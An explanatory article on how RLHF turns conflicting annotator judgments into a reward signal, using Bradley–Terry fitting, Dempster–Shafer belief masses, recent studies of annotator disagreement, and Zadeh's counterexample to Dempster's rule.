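# Combining conflicting human judgments into a reward signal without false consensus

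## From human comparisons to a reward, and from opinions to belief masses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour, whereas older methods needed a score that an engineer had written in advance. It suits tasks where people can recognise success more easily than they can define it, such as answering a question helpfully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to work on learning from preferences that two research groups began independently in 2011. RLHF became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI named it as the method behind ChatGPT.

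The judgments come from many people, who often disagree about which of two responses is better, but training needs one number for each response, so the disagreement has to be removed at some step in between. Evidence theory, a branch of the mathematics of uncertainty developed in the 1960s and 1970s, deals with the similar problem of merging sources that may contradict one another. It distinguishes kinds of doubt that a single number combines, which makes it useful for tracing what happens to a disagreement as judgments are turned into a reward.

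### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. First, developers take a language model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on example answers until it responds to requests. Next, people called annotators compare pairs of the model's responses, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to write responses that score well. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, took roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 100,000 prompts with comparisons for the second and another 100,000 prompts for the third.

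In the comparison step, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and marks a preference. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers usually reduce each rating to one chosen and one rejected response before training, which discards most of this detail. Meta used the strength of the preference when training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank at larger scale.

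To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, the chance that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 0.73, since only the difference matters. Equal rewards give 0.5.

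Fitting infers the rewards from the recorded choices. The developers adjust the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible by minimising a loss, −log P for the response that the annotator chose. With the rewards above, a vote for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a vote for B adds 1.31. Each vote for A pushes the reward difference up with a gradient of size 0.27, and each vote for B pushes it down with a gradient of size 0.73. On a pair with many votes, and with a reward model flexible enough to fit them, these gradients cancel when 73 of every 100 votes favour A. The fitted reward difference therefore encodes the share of votes for A.

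The meaning of that share depends on who cast the votes. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry model as an account of a noisy or unreliable labeller, in which there is one underlying reward and people sometimes answer against it. On this reading, the 27 votes for B are mistakes. They could equally be the considered opinion of 27 people who consistently prefer B, and the formula would still give 0.73.

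Once the reward model is ready, the policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity that it tries to raise is

average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and optimizing the policy too hard against it produces responses that score well without being better. The annotators play no part at this stage, so if the reward model has not preserved their disagreement, the policy cannot recover it.

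RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and use language models for much of the judging. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent, but notes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Human judgment probably matters most on questions whose answers no program can check, and people can reasonably disagree about those questions.

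The single score rests on a strong assumption about what people want. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out that the optimisation methods came from control problems with one clear goal, whereas a reward model learns from the aggregate choices of many crowdworkers. The usual justification for a single scale is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which proves that one utility function can represent preferences that satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, the preferences in RLHF satisfy essentially none of these conditions. They drift, depend on framing and have several dimensions. The theorem also concerns only one person's preferences, so even if an annotator met every axiom, her utility function would not represent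 the panel's preferences.

### One annotator's opinion as belief masses

An annotator who gives A a 50% chance of being the better response may have found strong points in both responses. She may also have no idea which is better, because both concern the tax law of a country she knows nothing about. A probability of 0.5 fits either case, but evidence theory distinguishes them by allowing belief to be assigned to sets of answers as well as to single answers.

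Arthur Dempster developed the basic ideas in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer generalized them in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). Most people call the result Dempster–Shafer theory. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (2000) objects that this name covers several models that share the same mathematics but differ in what it means. The definitions here follow Smets's version, in which masses represent a person's beliefs directly, without assuming an underlying probability.

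The frame, written Ω, is the set of mutually exclusive answers to a question. For a comparison, Ω = {A, B}, where A is short for "response A is better". A mass function m spreads a total of 1 over the subsets of the frame:

- m(A) is belief that supports A outright, and m(B) is the same for B.
- m(Ω), the ignorance mass, is belief that supports "A or B" and nothing more specific.
- m(∅), the mass on the empty set, stands for contradiction. It is zero for every individual opinion in this section.

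*Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets* (Denœux, 2020) offers one account of where such numbers might come from. A piece of evidence has several possible interpretations, each with a probability, and each interpretation points to a set of answers. For example, an annotator comparing medical answers A and B seems to remember that the dose in B is dangerous. She gives a probability of 0.6 to her memory being right, which would make A the better answer. She gives 0.1 to having confused two drugs, in which case the dangerous dose is the one in A. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that she is remembering something unrelated, which would tell her nothing about which answer is better. Her masses are m(A) = 0.6, m(B) = 0.1 and m(Ω) = 0.3.

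The belief in an answer, bel, is the total mass on non-empty sets contained in it, so bel(A) = 0.6 and bel(B) = 0.1. The plausibility, pl, is the total mass on sets that overlap it, so pl(A) = 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and pl(B) = 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Belief is the support an answer already has, and plausibility is the most it could have if all the uncommitted mass moved to it. The difference between them is 0.3 for both answers, which is the ignorance mass. When all the mass is on single answers, belief equals plausibility and the mass function is an ordinary probability distribution.

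Smets illustrates the difference with a murder case. You have no prior reason to suspect either sex, and a witness you consider 70% reliable testifies that the killer is a man. A standard probability calculation splits the unreliable 30% evenly between the sexes, giving 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 for a man. Smets assigns a belief of 0.7 to a man and 0 to a woman, and leaves 0.3 uncommitted, because no testimony supports the additional 0.15.

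People still have to act on such opinions, and an annotator has to press a button. Smets and Kennes (1994), in *The transferable belief model*, therefore separate two levels. At the first a person holds beliefs as masses. At the second she converts them into probabilities in order to decide, and these are called pignistic, from the Latin word for a wager. The conversion divides each mass equally among the answers in its set:

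BetP(ω) = sum, over all sets S that contain ω, of m(S) / (|S| × (1 − m(∅))),

where |S| is the number of answers in S. With two answers and no mass on the empty set, this reduces to BetP(A) = m(A) + m(Ω)/2. The annotator with the medical answers gets 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 for A, odds of three to one. The murder witness yields 0.85, the same figure as the standard calculation. The two methods would place the same bet, and only one of them keeps a record of how much of it rests on testimony.

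Smets justifies the equal division by deriving the formula from a story. Two friends will toss a fair coin to decide which of them visits you, and you can buy only one drink. To choose it, you could work out betting odds for each friend's wishes and average the odds, or average your beliefs about the two friends and convert the result to odds. It seems reasonable that both methods should lead to the same drink. The formula above is the only one that meets this requirement and two technical conditions (relabelling the answers changes nothing, and an impossible answer gets probability zero).

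The odds depend on how many answers the question allows. If the frame also contained "tie", a completely ignorant annotator's odds on A would fall from one half to one third, but her belief in A would stay at zero because she had learned nothing about the responses.

### Three panels with the same odds

The same notation can describe a disagreement. Each of the three panels below shows an invented example with two annotators.

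| Panel | First annotator | Second annotator | Average masses | BetP(A) of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | m(A) = 0.45, m(B) = 0.45, m(Ω) = 0.1 | m(A) = 0.45, m(B) = 0.45, m(Ω) = 0.1 | m(A) = 0.45, m(B) = 0.45, m(Ω) = 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Split | m(A) = 0.9, m(Ω) = 0.1 | m(B) = 0.9, m(Ω) = 0.1 | m(A) = 0.45, m(B) = 0.45, m(Ω) = 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Uninformed | m(Ω) = 1 | m(Ω) = 1 | m(Ω) = 1 | 0.5 |

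In the torn panel, both people see a strong case for each response. In the split panel, one person firmly prefers A and the other firmly prefers B. In the uninformed panel, neither person has any basis for a preference.

As with the two friends and the drink, the average is the right belief to hold about the answer of one annotator picked by a coin toss. For the split panel, m(A) is (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45, m(B) is (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45 and m(Ω) stays at 0.1. These are exactly the masses of the torn panel, so the average doesn't distinguish two people who are each torn between A and B from two people who contradict each other.

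The uninformed panel is still distinguishable at this point, because its belief in A is 0 and its plausibility is 1, while the other two panels have a belief of 0.45 and a plausibility of 0.55. Converting to betting odds removes that difference too. The probability of A becomes 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 for the torn and split panels, and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for the uninformed panel. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.5 corresponds to equal rewards, so a policy trained on that number would get the same signal in all three cases.

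A developer would have good reason to distinguish torn, split and uninformed panels. If the panel is torn, either response will serve both annotators about equally well. If it is split, each response will satisfy one annotator and displease the other, and the policy might do better to ask what the user wants or to set out both positions. If it is uninformed, the sensible step is to find annotators who know the subject.

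The rating format can lose some of the information before anyone applies a formula. On a five-point scale, the split panel would mark opposite ends, while torn and uninformed annotators would probably all mark "tie", so the ratings would distinguish the split panel but not torn annotators from uninformed ones. With only two buttons, torn and uninformed annotators have to pick more or less at random. If two of them pick independently with even chances, they choose the same response half the time, and the dataset then records agreement on a response that neither prefers.

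That last outcome is a small case of false consensus, which is an output that shows agreement, or a settled answer, not found in the annotators' judgments. A more famous case from evidence theory is Lotfi Zadeh's counterexample, where a combination rule returns certainty for an answer that both sources considered very unlikely. Merging can also hide conflict less obviously. A 0.5 from the split panel looks like indifference, and moving the panel's contradictory beliefs into m(Ω) would make two firm opinions look like ignorance. A simple test for any method of merging annotators, whether from evidence theory or machine learning, is therefore whether its output distinguishes the three panels.

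## Why annotators disagree

Torn, split and uninformed panels differ in what their members believe, but a preference dataset usually records only their votes. When four annotators divide two against two, anyone who merges their votes has to assume a reason for the disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on disagreement in language data and separates random variation, which is noise, from systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict. Collecting more votes averages out the random variation, which makes the systematic variation easier to see but doesn't remove it.

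### Four causes of a divided vote

Suppose a user asks about a headache that has lasted three days, and annotators compare a short answer A with a long answer B.

One annotator votes for response B because she misses a line that recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller. This is a mistake, and she would change her vote if someone pointed the line out. An ideal method would correct or outvote her, and would give her votes less weight in future if she often missed such things. Majority voting handles such mistakes well when most annotators are right and they err independently.

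Annotators may also read the task differently. Given a message from a user who describes a pain, one annotator thinks the user wants to know what to do tonight, and another thinks the user wants to know what could be causing it. Each may pick the best answer under her own reading. An average of their votes doesn't measure how well a response answers either question, so an ideal method would keep the two readings apart. The developer could then clarify the instructions or train the policy to ask users what they mean.

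Two annotators who read the question the same way can still differ in their tastes or values. One may like brief answers, or believe that a chatbot should tell people with chronic pain to see a doctor and say little else. No further fact about the responses would settle the disagreement. An ideal method would record how many people hold each view and, if possible, which people. How the policy should respond to the split is a separate decision, which developers shouldn't make by accident when they merge the judgments.

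Finally, an annotator may have no stable preference. She picks a response because the interface requires it, and might pick the other one tomorrow. Her vote carries little information about which response is better, so an ideal method would treat it as ignorance and put most of her mass on Ω.

All four causes can produce the same two-against-two vote. The noisy-labeller reading of the Bradley–Terry model treats every one of them as a mistake.

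### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Developers often publish preference datasets with the votes already merged. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained and released the individual votes behind two such datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair, either calling it a tie or marking one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators each. These annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 instead of comparing the two directly, and the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

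A pair counted as diverging if the annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, which is the nearest equivalent to a split panel. The researchers also measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

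Disagreement is common in both datasets, but these figures don't show that MultiPref's annotators were more divided, because the two rating formats differ and the format affects how much disagreement appears. Xu and Jurgens report, for instance, that finer rating scales produce more variation than two-way labels. Disagreement is easy to overlook because the original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs where it was high.

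To find out what the disputes were about, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the categories in the same way. The table gives the frequency of each category. Its last column matches the categories to the four causes above, but this matching is an interpretation and not part of their taxonomy.

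| Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | Different readings |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Taste |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Taste |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Taste, or different readings of who is asking |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Values |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% | Values, or a mistake about what the model can do |
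| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | Values |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% | Taste or values |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Mistakes, or different views of how much an error matters |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can belong to several categories. Disputes about length are the most common. For example, two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program) is an underspecified task. In one response, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Disputes about refusals are frequent in MultiPref and rare in HelpSteer2, probably because MultiPref takes some of its prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built for training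 harmless assistants.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. They found that errors in a response played a part in at most a quarter of the disputes, which supports this conclusion. But they inferred the annotators' motives by reading the responses instead of asking, and the researchers' own labels agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Many pairs differ in length, but that may not have decided the vote. The taxonomy also has no category for annotators without a preference. To detect them, the researchers would have needed to ask the same person twice.

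### Answers without a stable preference

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many survey respondents gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. He called such answers non-attitudes. According to Xu and Jurgens, a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues found that annotators also gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

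*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, and that developers should check whether a preference exists before deciding how to combine it with others. The researchers looked for contradictions in the datasets PRISM, where people from many countries rate chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

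The PRISM figure is fragile. A robustness check in the same paper, on a much larger pool of pairs, gives a rate of about 55%. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 involved identical response texts, and a person may have good reason to score two different texts differently.

The clearest evidence on why annotators disagree comes from 44 cases in which the same annotator scored the same response to the same prompt differently. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases, including this one, as non-attitudes. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration is on their mind. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same reader could see as balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases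 to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled opinion. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how often annotators contradict themselves. The researchers also based the classification partly on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content.

PluriHarms tested whether wording changed people's ratings, using three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. An annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases and stayed within 15 points of each other in 71%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

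Members of both the torn and uninformed panels can change their answers when asked again. The annotator who wavered about Kanye West had grounds for both scores, like a member of the torn panel, whereas nobody has much basis for a view on "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Repeating a question can therefore reveal a split panel, whose members each stick to their opposing answers, but it can't distinguish a torn annotator from an uninformed one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" button, which would help with that.

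### Does filtering remove noise or people?

When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The new labels are better if the removed annotators were answering at random, but the filter has created false consensus if those annotators had a different view of harm.

The answer depends on how the filter defines inconsistency, and it doesn't use repeated questions. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and each theme with at least five of that person's ratings, they calculated

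inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of her ratings.

A ratio well below 1 means that an annotator's ratings cluster by theme. The researchers interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but an annotator who applies a clear rule can also have a ratio near 1. Suppose she reads six prompts about self-harm. She gives a 20 to each of the three that ask how to keep someone safe and an 80 to each of the three that ask for methods. The mean is 50 and every rating is 30 points from it, so the variance is 900. If random sets of her ratings also have a variance of about 900, her ratio is about 1, and the filter would count her as unreliable. An annotator who gave an 80 to every prompt that mentioned self-harm would have a variance of 0 and pass the filter.

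The results fit this worry. Annotators with high ratios also gave lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65), and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points higher than the other half. The paper's abstract presents 13 points as the effect of filtering, but that is the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much. Ghafouri and colleagues take the correlation as evidence that inconsistency biases labels toward permissiveness, but it could equally mean that permissive annotators distinguish more finely between prompts on the same theme.

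A simulation in the paper's appendix drew panels of five from all annotators, from the low-ratio half, and from the high-ratio half. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, the majority label flipped for 17 prompts with low-ratio panels and for 11 with high-ratio panels. Harm labels from small panels therefore depend on which annotators are in the pool, whether or not the excluded ones were careless.

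Demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so the filter probably doesn't exclude one social group. However, it does seem to exclude the viewpoint of people who consider fewer prompts harmful. It is also poorly targeted, because the theme accounted for more than four times as much of the variation in the ratio as the annotator did in the researchers' statistical model. A person whose answers are unstable on one subject may be steady on another, and removing her discards the steady answers too. The paper does not establish whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

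Repeating a few questions would be a better test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between, which they estimate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. A developer could then move the mass of an unstable answer to Ω and leave the annotator's other answers unchanged. This test can still miss misunderstood instructions, because an annotator may misunderstand them in the same way every time.

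### What a forced choice creates and hides

Most preference datasets record which response annotators prefer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each response was acceptable. They collected recurring topics from Malaysian online discussions and used a language model to turn these into prompts on subjects such as language policy and religion. Language models then wrote three responses to each prompt. Three participants rated each response on its own, so a participant could accept all three, some or none. After quality checks, 107 prompts remained.

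For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three raters. Only 21 prompts had just one such response. In one example, about the use of Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a pragmatic answer about office practice, and two also accepted an answer about language and national identity. A method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the second answer, even though a majority accepted it.

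The sample is small, and with three raters a majority is easy to reach. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, two or more responses would have reached a majority on about 80% of the prompts, almost exactly the 79% the researchers observed. Their result is therefore evidence that people often find several responses acceptable, but not that they agree on which ones. A stricter count gives slightly more support for real agreement. All three raters accepted the same two or three responses on 21.5% of the prompts, compared with about 18% under random acceptance.

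Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice can create false agreement, because a dataset in which everyone must pick one response will always contain a winner. It can also create false disagreement when two annotators would be happy with either A or B but happen to pick different ones. Forced choice can hide real disagreement too. Suppose one annotator thinks A is excellent, and another thinks both responses are unacceptable but finds A slightly less bad. Both vote for A, and the dataset shows a unanimous preference for a response that one of them would never want a chatbot to give.

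Separate acceptability ratings prevent these errors but can hide other disagreements, since two people who accept both responses may still have strong and opposite preferences between them. Asking annotators for both acceptability ratings and a preference would require more judgments, but it would distinguish disagreement about which response is best from disagreement about which responses are tolerable.

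### Same qualities, different weights

People who prefer different responses may still see them in much the same way. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a judgment into perception, which is how two responses compare on attributes such as clarity or detail, and prioritization, which is how much each attribute counts toward the overall choice. Most of its evidence concerns language models acting as judges. Twenty-one models compared about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes. When two models preferred different responses overall, they still agreed on which response had more of an attribute in 85.9% of comparisons. That average leaves out two models strongly biased by the order of the responses, and comparisons in which a model's answer changed when the order did. Including the two models lowers the average to 83.6%.

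The human evidence is much thinner, with seven people judging 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. On average, two raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on attributes 92.8% of the time. The researchers selected the pairs and asked about only two or three attributes for each, which probably made agreement easier. In one case, a user announced that "yes" would now mean "no" and asked whether the chatbot understood. All seven raters found response A more direct and response B more heavily qualified, but four preferred A, two preferred B and one made no definite choice.

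To estimate priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula much like the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)).

Each d records which response has more of an attribute, each w is the weight the judge gives that attribute, and b is the judge's general leaning toward A. Suppose that A is more concise (d₁ = 1), B is more thorough (d₂ = −1) and b is 0. A judge with weights of 2 for concision and 1 for thoroughness has a 73% chance of preferring A. With the weights reversed, the chance is 27%. The average is 50%, the same as for a single judge with equal weights, so averaging hides the difference in priorities just as it hid the difference between the split and torn panels.

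The models' fitted weights differed between judges but were highly reproducible for each judge, which suggests real priorities rather than noise. Refitting the weights to match reference labels from people, AI systems or benchmarks, while leaving the attribute judgments unchanged, raised the models' average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%.

Perception matters more when the dispute concerns facts. When two models chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for harmfulness. A developer could collect attribute ratings alongside the overall vote to help identify why annotators disagree. Disagreement about accuracy would suggest a mistake that someone could check. If annotators agreed on the attributes but chose different winners, that would suggest they differ in their values or in how they read the task.

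Attribute ratings alone wouldn't distinguish those last two causes. In another of the human cases, a user mentioned a plan to watch *Batman Begins* the next day. One response gave facts about the film and the other wished the user a good time. All seven raters found the first more informative and the second warmer, and five of them preferred the second. The rater who preferred the first may value information more or may have read the message as a request for it, and a developer would have to ask the rater to find out which.

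## Dempster's rule and Zadeh's counterexample

Developers can rarely go back and question every annotator, so they have to combine the opinions they have. The average used for the three panels gives the right belief about one annotator picked at random. Dempster's rule, the original combination rule of evidence theory, instead treats opinions as separate pieces of evidence about one question, so two modest reasons for the same answer add up to a stronger one.

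### How the rule works

The annotator who seemed to remember a dangerous dose in medical answer B had masses of m(A) = 0.6, m(B) = 0.1 and m(Ω) = 0.3. A colleague instead checks whether each answer mentions a known side effect, and leans towards B with m(B) = 0.5 and m(Ω) = 0.5.

Dempster's rule combines them by multiplying each of her masses by each of the colleague's. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, each product is the probability that both readings hold. The rule then intersects the two sets, because an answer that fits both readings must lie in both.

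| | Colleague: B (0.5) | Colleague: Ω (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator: A (0.6) | 0.30, no common answer | 0.30 for A |
| Annotator: B (0.1) | 0.05 for B | 0.05 for B |
| Annotator: Ω (0.3) | 0.15 for B | 0.15 for Ω |

The products add up to 0.30 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.15 for Ω. The remaining 0.30 falls on a contradictory pair, and this is the conflict mass κ. Dempster's rule discards it and divides everything else by 1 − κ = 0.7, which gives m(A) = 0.43, m(B) = 0.36 and m(Ω) = 0.21. In symbols, for any non-empty set S,

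m(S) = (sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs with X ∩ Y = S) / (1 − κ),

κ = sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs with X ∩ Y = ∅.

The division works like conditioning in ordinary probability. If both pieces of evidence are sound, they can't point to contradictory answers, so the rule excludes contradictory pairs and redistributes their probability among the remaining pairs in proportion to the probability each already has.

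The order of the sources doesn't affect the result, and neither does adding a completely ignorant source. If κ is 1, the formula becomes 0/0 and the rule is undefined. κ can't be recovered from the result. One person with masses of 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21, combined with someone who knew nothing, would produce the same output with no conflict.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, a Berkeley computer scientist, challenged the rule in a 1979 memo. In his best-known example, two doctors examine the same patient, who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis, the other assigns 0.99 to concussion, and both assign the remaining 0.01 to a tumour.

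| First doctor | Second doctor | Product | Common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | Concussion | 0.9801 | None |
| Meningitis | Tumour | 0.0099 | None |
| Tumour | Concussion | 0.0099 | None |
| Tumour | Tumour | 0.0001 | Tumour |

The conflict mass κ is 0.9801 + 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. Dempster's rule divides the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − κ, also 0.0001, which gives the tumour a belief of 1 even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

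Zadeh blamed normalization, the division by 1 − κ. In a 1984 review of Shafer's book in *AI Magazine*, he objected that it suppresses an important part of what experts think. He imagined a defence minister asking experts where a foreign submarine is hiding in the country's waters. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two of ten experts name a certain bay, two name other places and six believe there is no submarine. The bay has the support of 20% of the experts, which rises to 50% if the minister disregards the six who named no location.

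Zadeh later proposed a condition that sources must meet before they can be combined. *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) recast the theory in terms of databases, and *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 1986, online 2013) developed the idea. Two sources are combinable only if a table with one row per individual and one column per source can match both sets of masses and have overlapping entries in every row. For example, one source might give 2/3 to one answer and 1/3 to another, while a second source reverses the numbers. In a table of three rows, at least one row must then contain a contradiction, so the sources are not combinable. Zadeh's doctors fail the condition much more badly, because none of the second doctor's entries overlaps with "meningitis".

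This condition would prevent the tumour result, but it would forbid many ordinary combinations of partly conflicting evidence. It also depends on reading masses as proportions of a population of individuals. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 1987, online 2013) presents another database model that treats masses as conditional distributions. Zadeh's restriction does not apply in that model.

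### Reliability and discounting

Shafer replied that the tumour is the correct answer if both doctors are perfectly reliable. Cohen sets out the argument in *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (1985, online 2013). The first doctor gives concussion no mass, so its plausibility is zero, and the second does the same for meningitis. If neither doctor can be wrong, only the tumour is left. Cohen also points out that Bayesian updating produces the same result when the doctors' numbers are likelihoods.

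According to a tutorial for belief-function software hosted by the R Project, Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the surprising result came from how Zadeh modelled the case, not from the rule. In the tutorial's alternative model, each doctor considers only two illnesses, and the patient may have any illness that either doctor considers. This gives a belief of 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion" and a plausibility of about 0.02 to the tumour. The model also replaces the assumption that both doctors are right with the weaker assumption that at least one of them is.

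In *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, Daniel adds that the doctors may be reliable while their recorded masses are not. A doctor who says "99% concussion" may not mean that meningitis is impossible. Daniel supposes that careful questioning would have given one doctor masses of 0.89 for concussion, 0.01 for a tumour and 0.10 for Ω, and the other 0.80 for meningitis, 0.01 for a tumour, 0.05 for "meningitis or tumour" and 0.14 for Ω. Dempster's rule then gives 0.55 for concussion, 0.35 for meningitis and 0.013 for a tumour.

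The standard way to represent doubt about a source is discounting. If α is the probability that the source is reliable, the formula described in *Analysis and Extension of the Evidential Reasoning Algorithm* (2019) multiplies every mass by α and moves the rest to ignorance:

m′(S) = α × m(S) for every set S other than Ω,

m′(Ω) = α × m(Ω) + (1 − α).

Cohen gives the example of a texture in aerial photographs that indicates a building 70% of the time. An analyst who thinks there is a 30% chance that these statistics don't apply to a new region would reduce the 0.7 for a building to 0.49 and the 0.3 for other objects to 0.21, and assign the remaining 0.30 to Ω.

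With 1% doubt about each of Zadeh's doctors, each has 0.9801 on the favoured illness, 0.0099 on the tumour and 0.01 on Ω. The surviving products are:

- meningitis: 0.9801 × 0.01 = 0.009801, and the same for concussion
- tumour: 0.0099² + 2 × 0.0099 × 0.01 = 0.000296
- Ω: 0.01² = 0.0001.

The remaining masses add up to 0.019998. Dividing each by this total gives 0.49 for meningitis, 0.49 for concussion, 0.0148 for the tumour and 0.005 for Ω. A doubt of 1% therefore reduces the belief in a tumour from 1 to about 0.015.

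The drop is so large because an unreliable doctor could now also explain the contradiction. Before anyone hears the reports, the chance that a particular doctor is unreliable is one in 100, whereas the chance that both doctors' evidence points to a tumour is about one in 10,000. Even a doubt of one in 10,000 about each doctor would reduce the belief in a tumour to 0.34. The certainty in Zadeh's example therefore requires more trust than anyone has in real doctors, let alone in crowdworkers.

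Cohen accepts Shafer's logic but objects that the result is too sensitive to small differences in doubt. If the doubt is 1% for the first doctor and 2% for the second, meningitis gets 0.656 and concussion 0.325. This is because meningitis remains possible mainly if the second doctor is wrong, which is twice as likely as the first doctor being wrong. Few people could estimate a difference of one percentage point, yet here it produces odds of about two to one. With doubts of 29% and 30%, the same difference would leave the illnesses nearly level, at about 0.42 and 0.40.

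Shafer also requires people to assess reliability as if they had not seen the reports. Cohen finds this unnatural, because a violent contradiction is itself a reason to trust the sources less. But Dempster's rule does some of this revision on its own. In the example with 1% doubt about each doctor, cases in which a given doctor is unreliable make up 0.01 of the surviving probability of 0.019998, so the probability that this doctor is unreliable rises from 1% to about 50%. If there is no initial doubt, however, no amount of contradiction creates any.

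Choosing the discount after seeing an unwelcome result is bad practice, and *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* condemns it as an ad hoc repair. A developer can avoid this by estimating each annotator's reliability beforehand, for instance from repeated questions or items with known answers. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) offers a general model for such cases.

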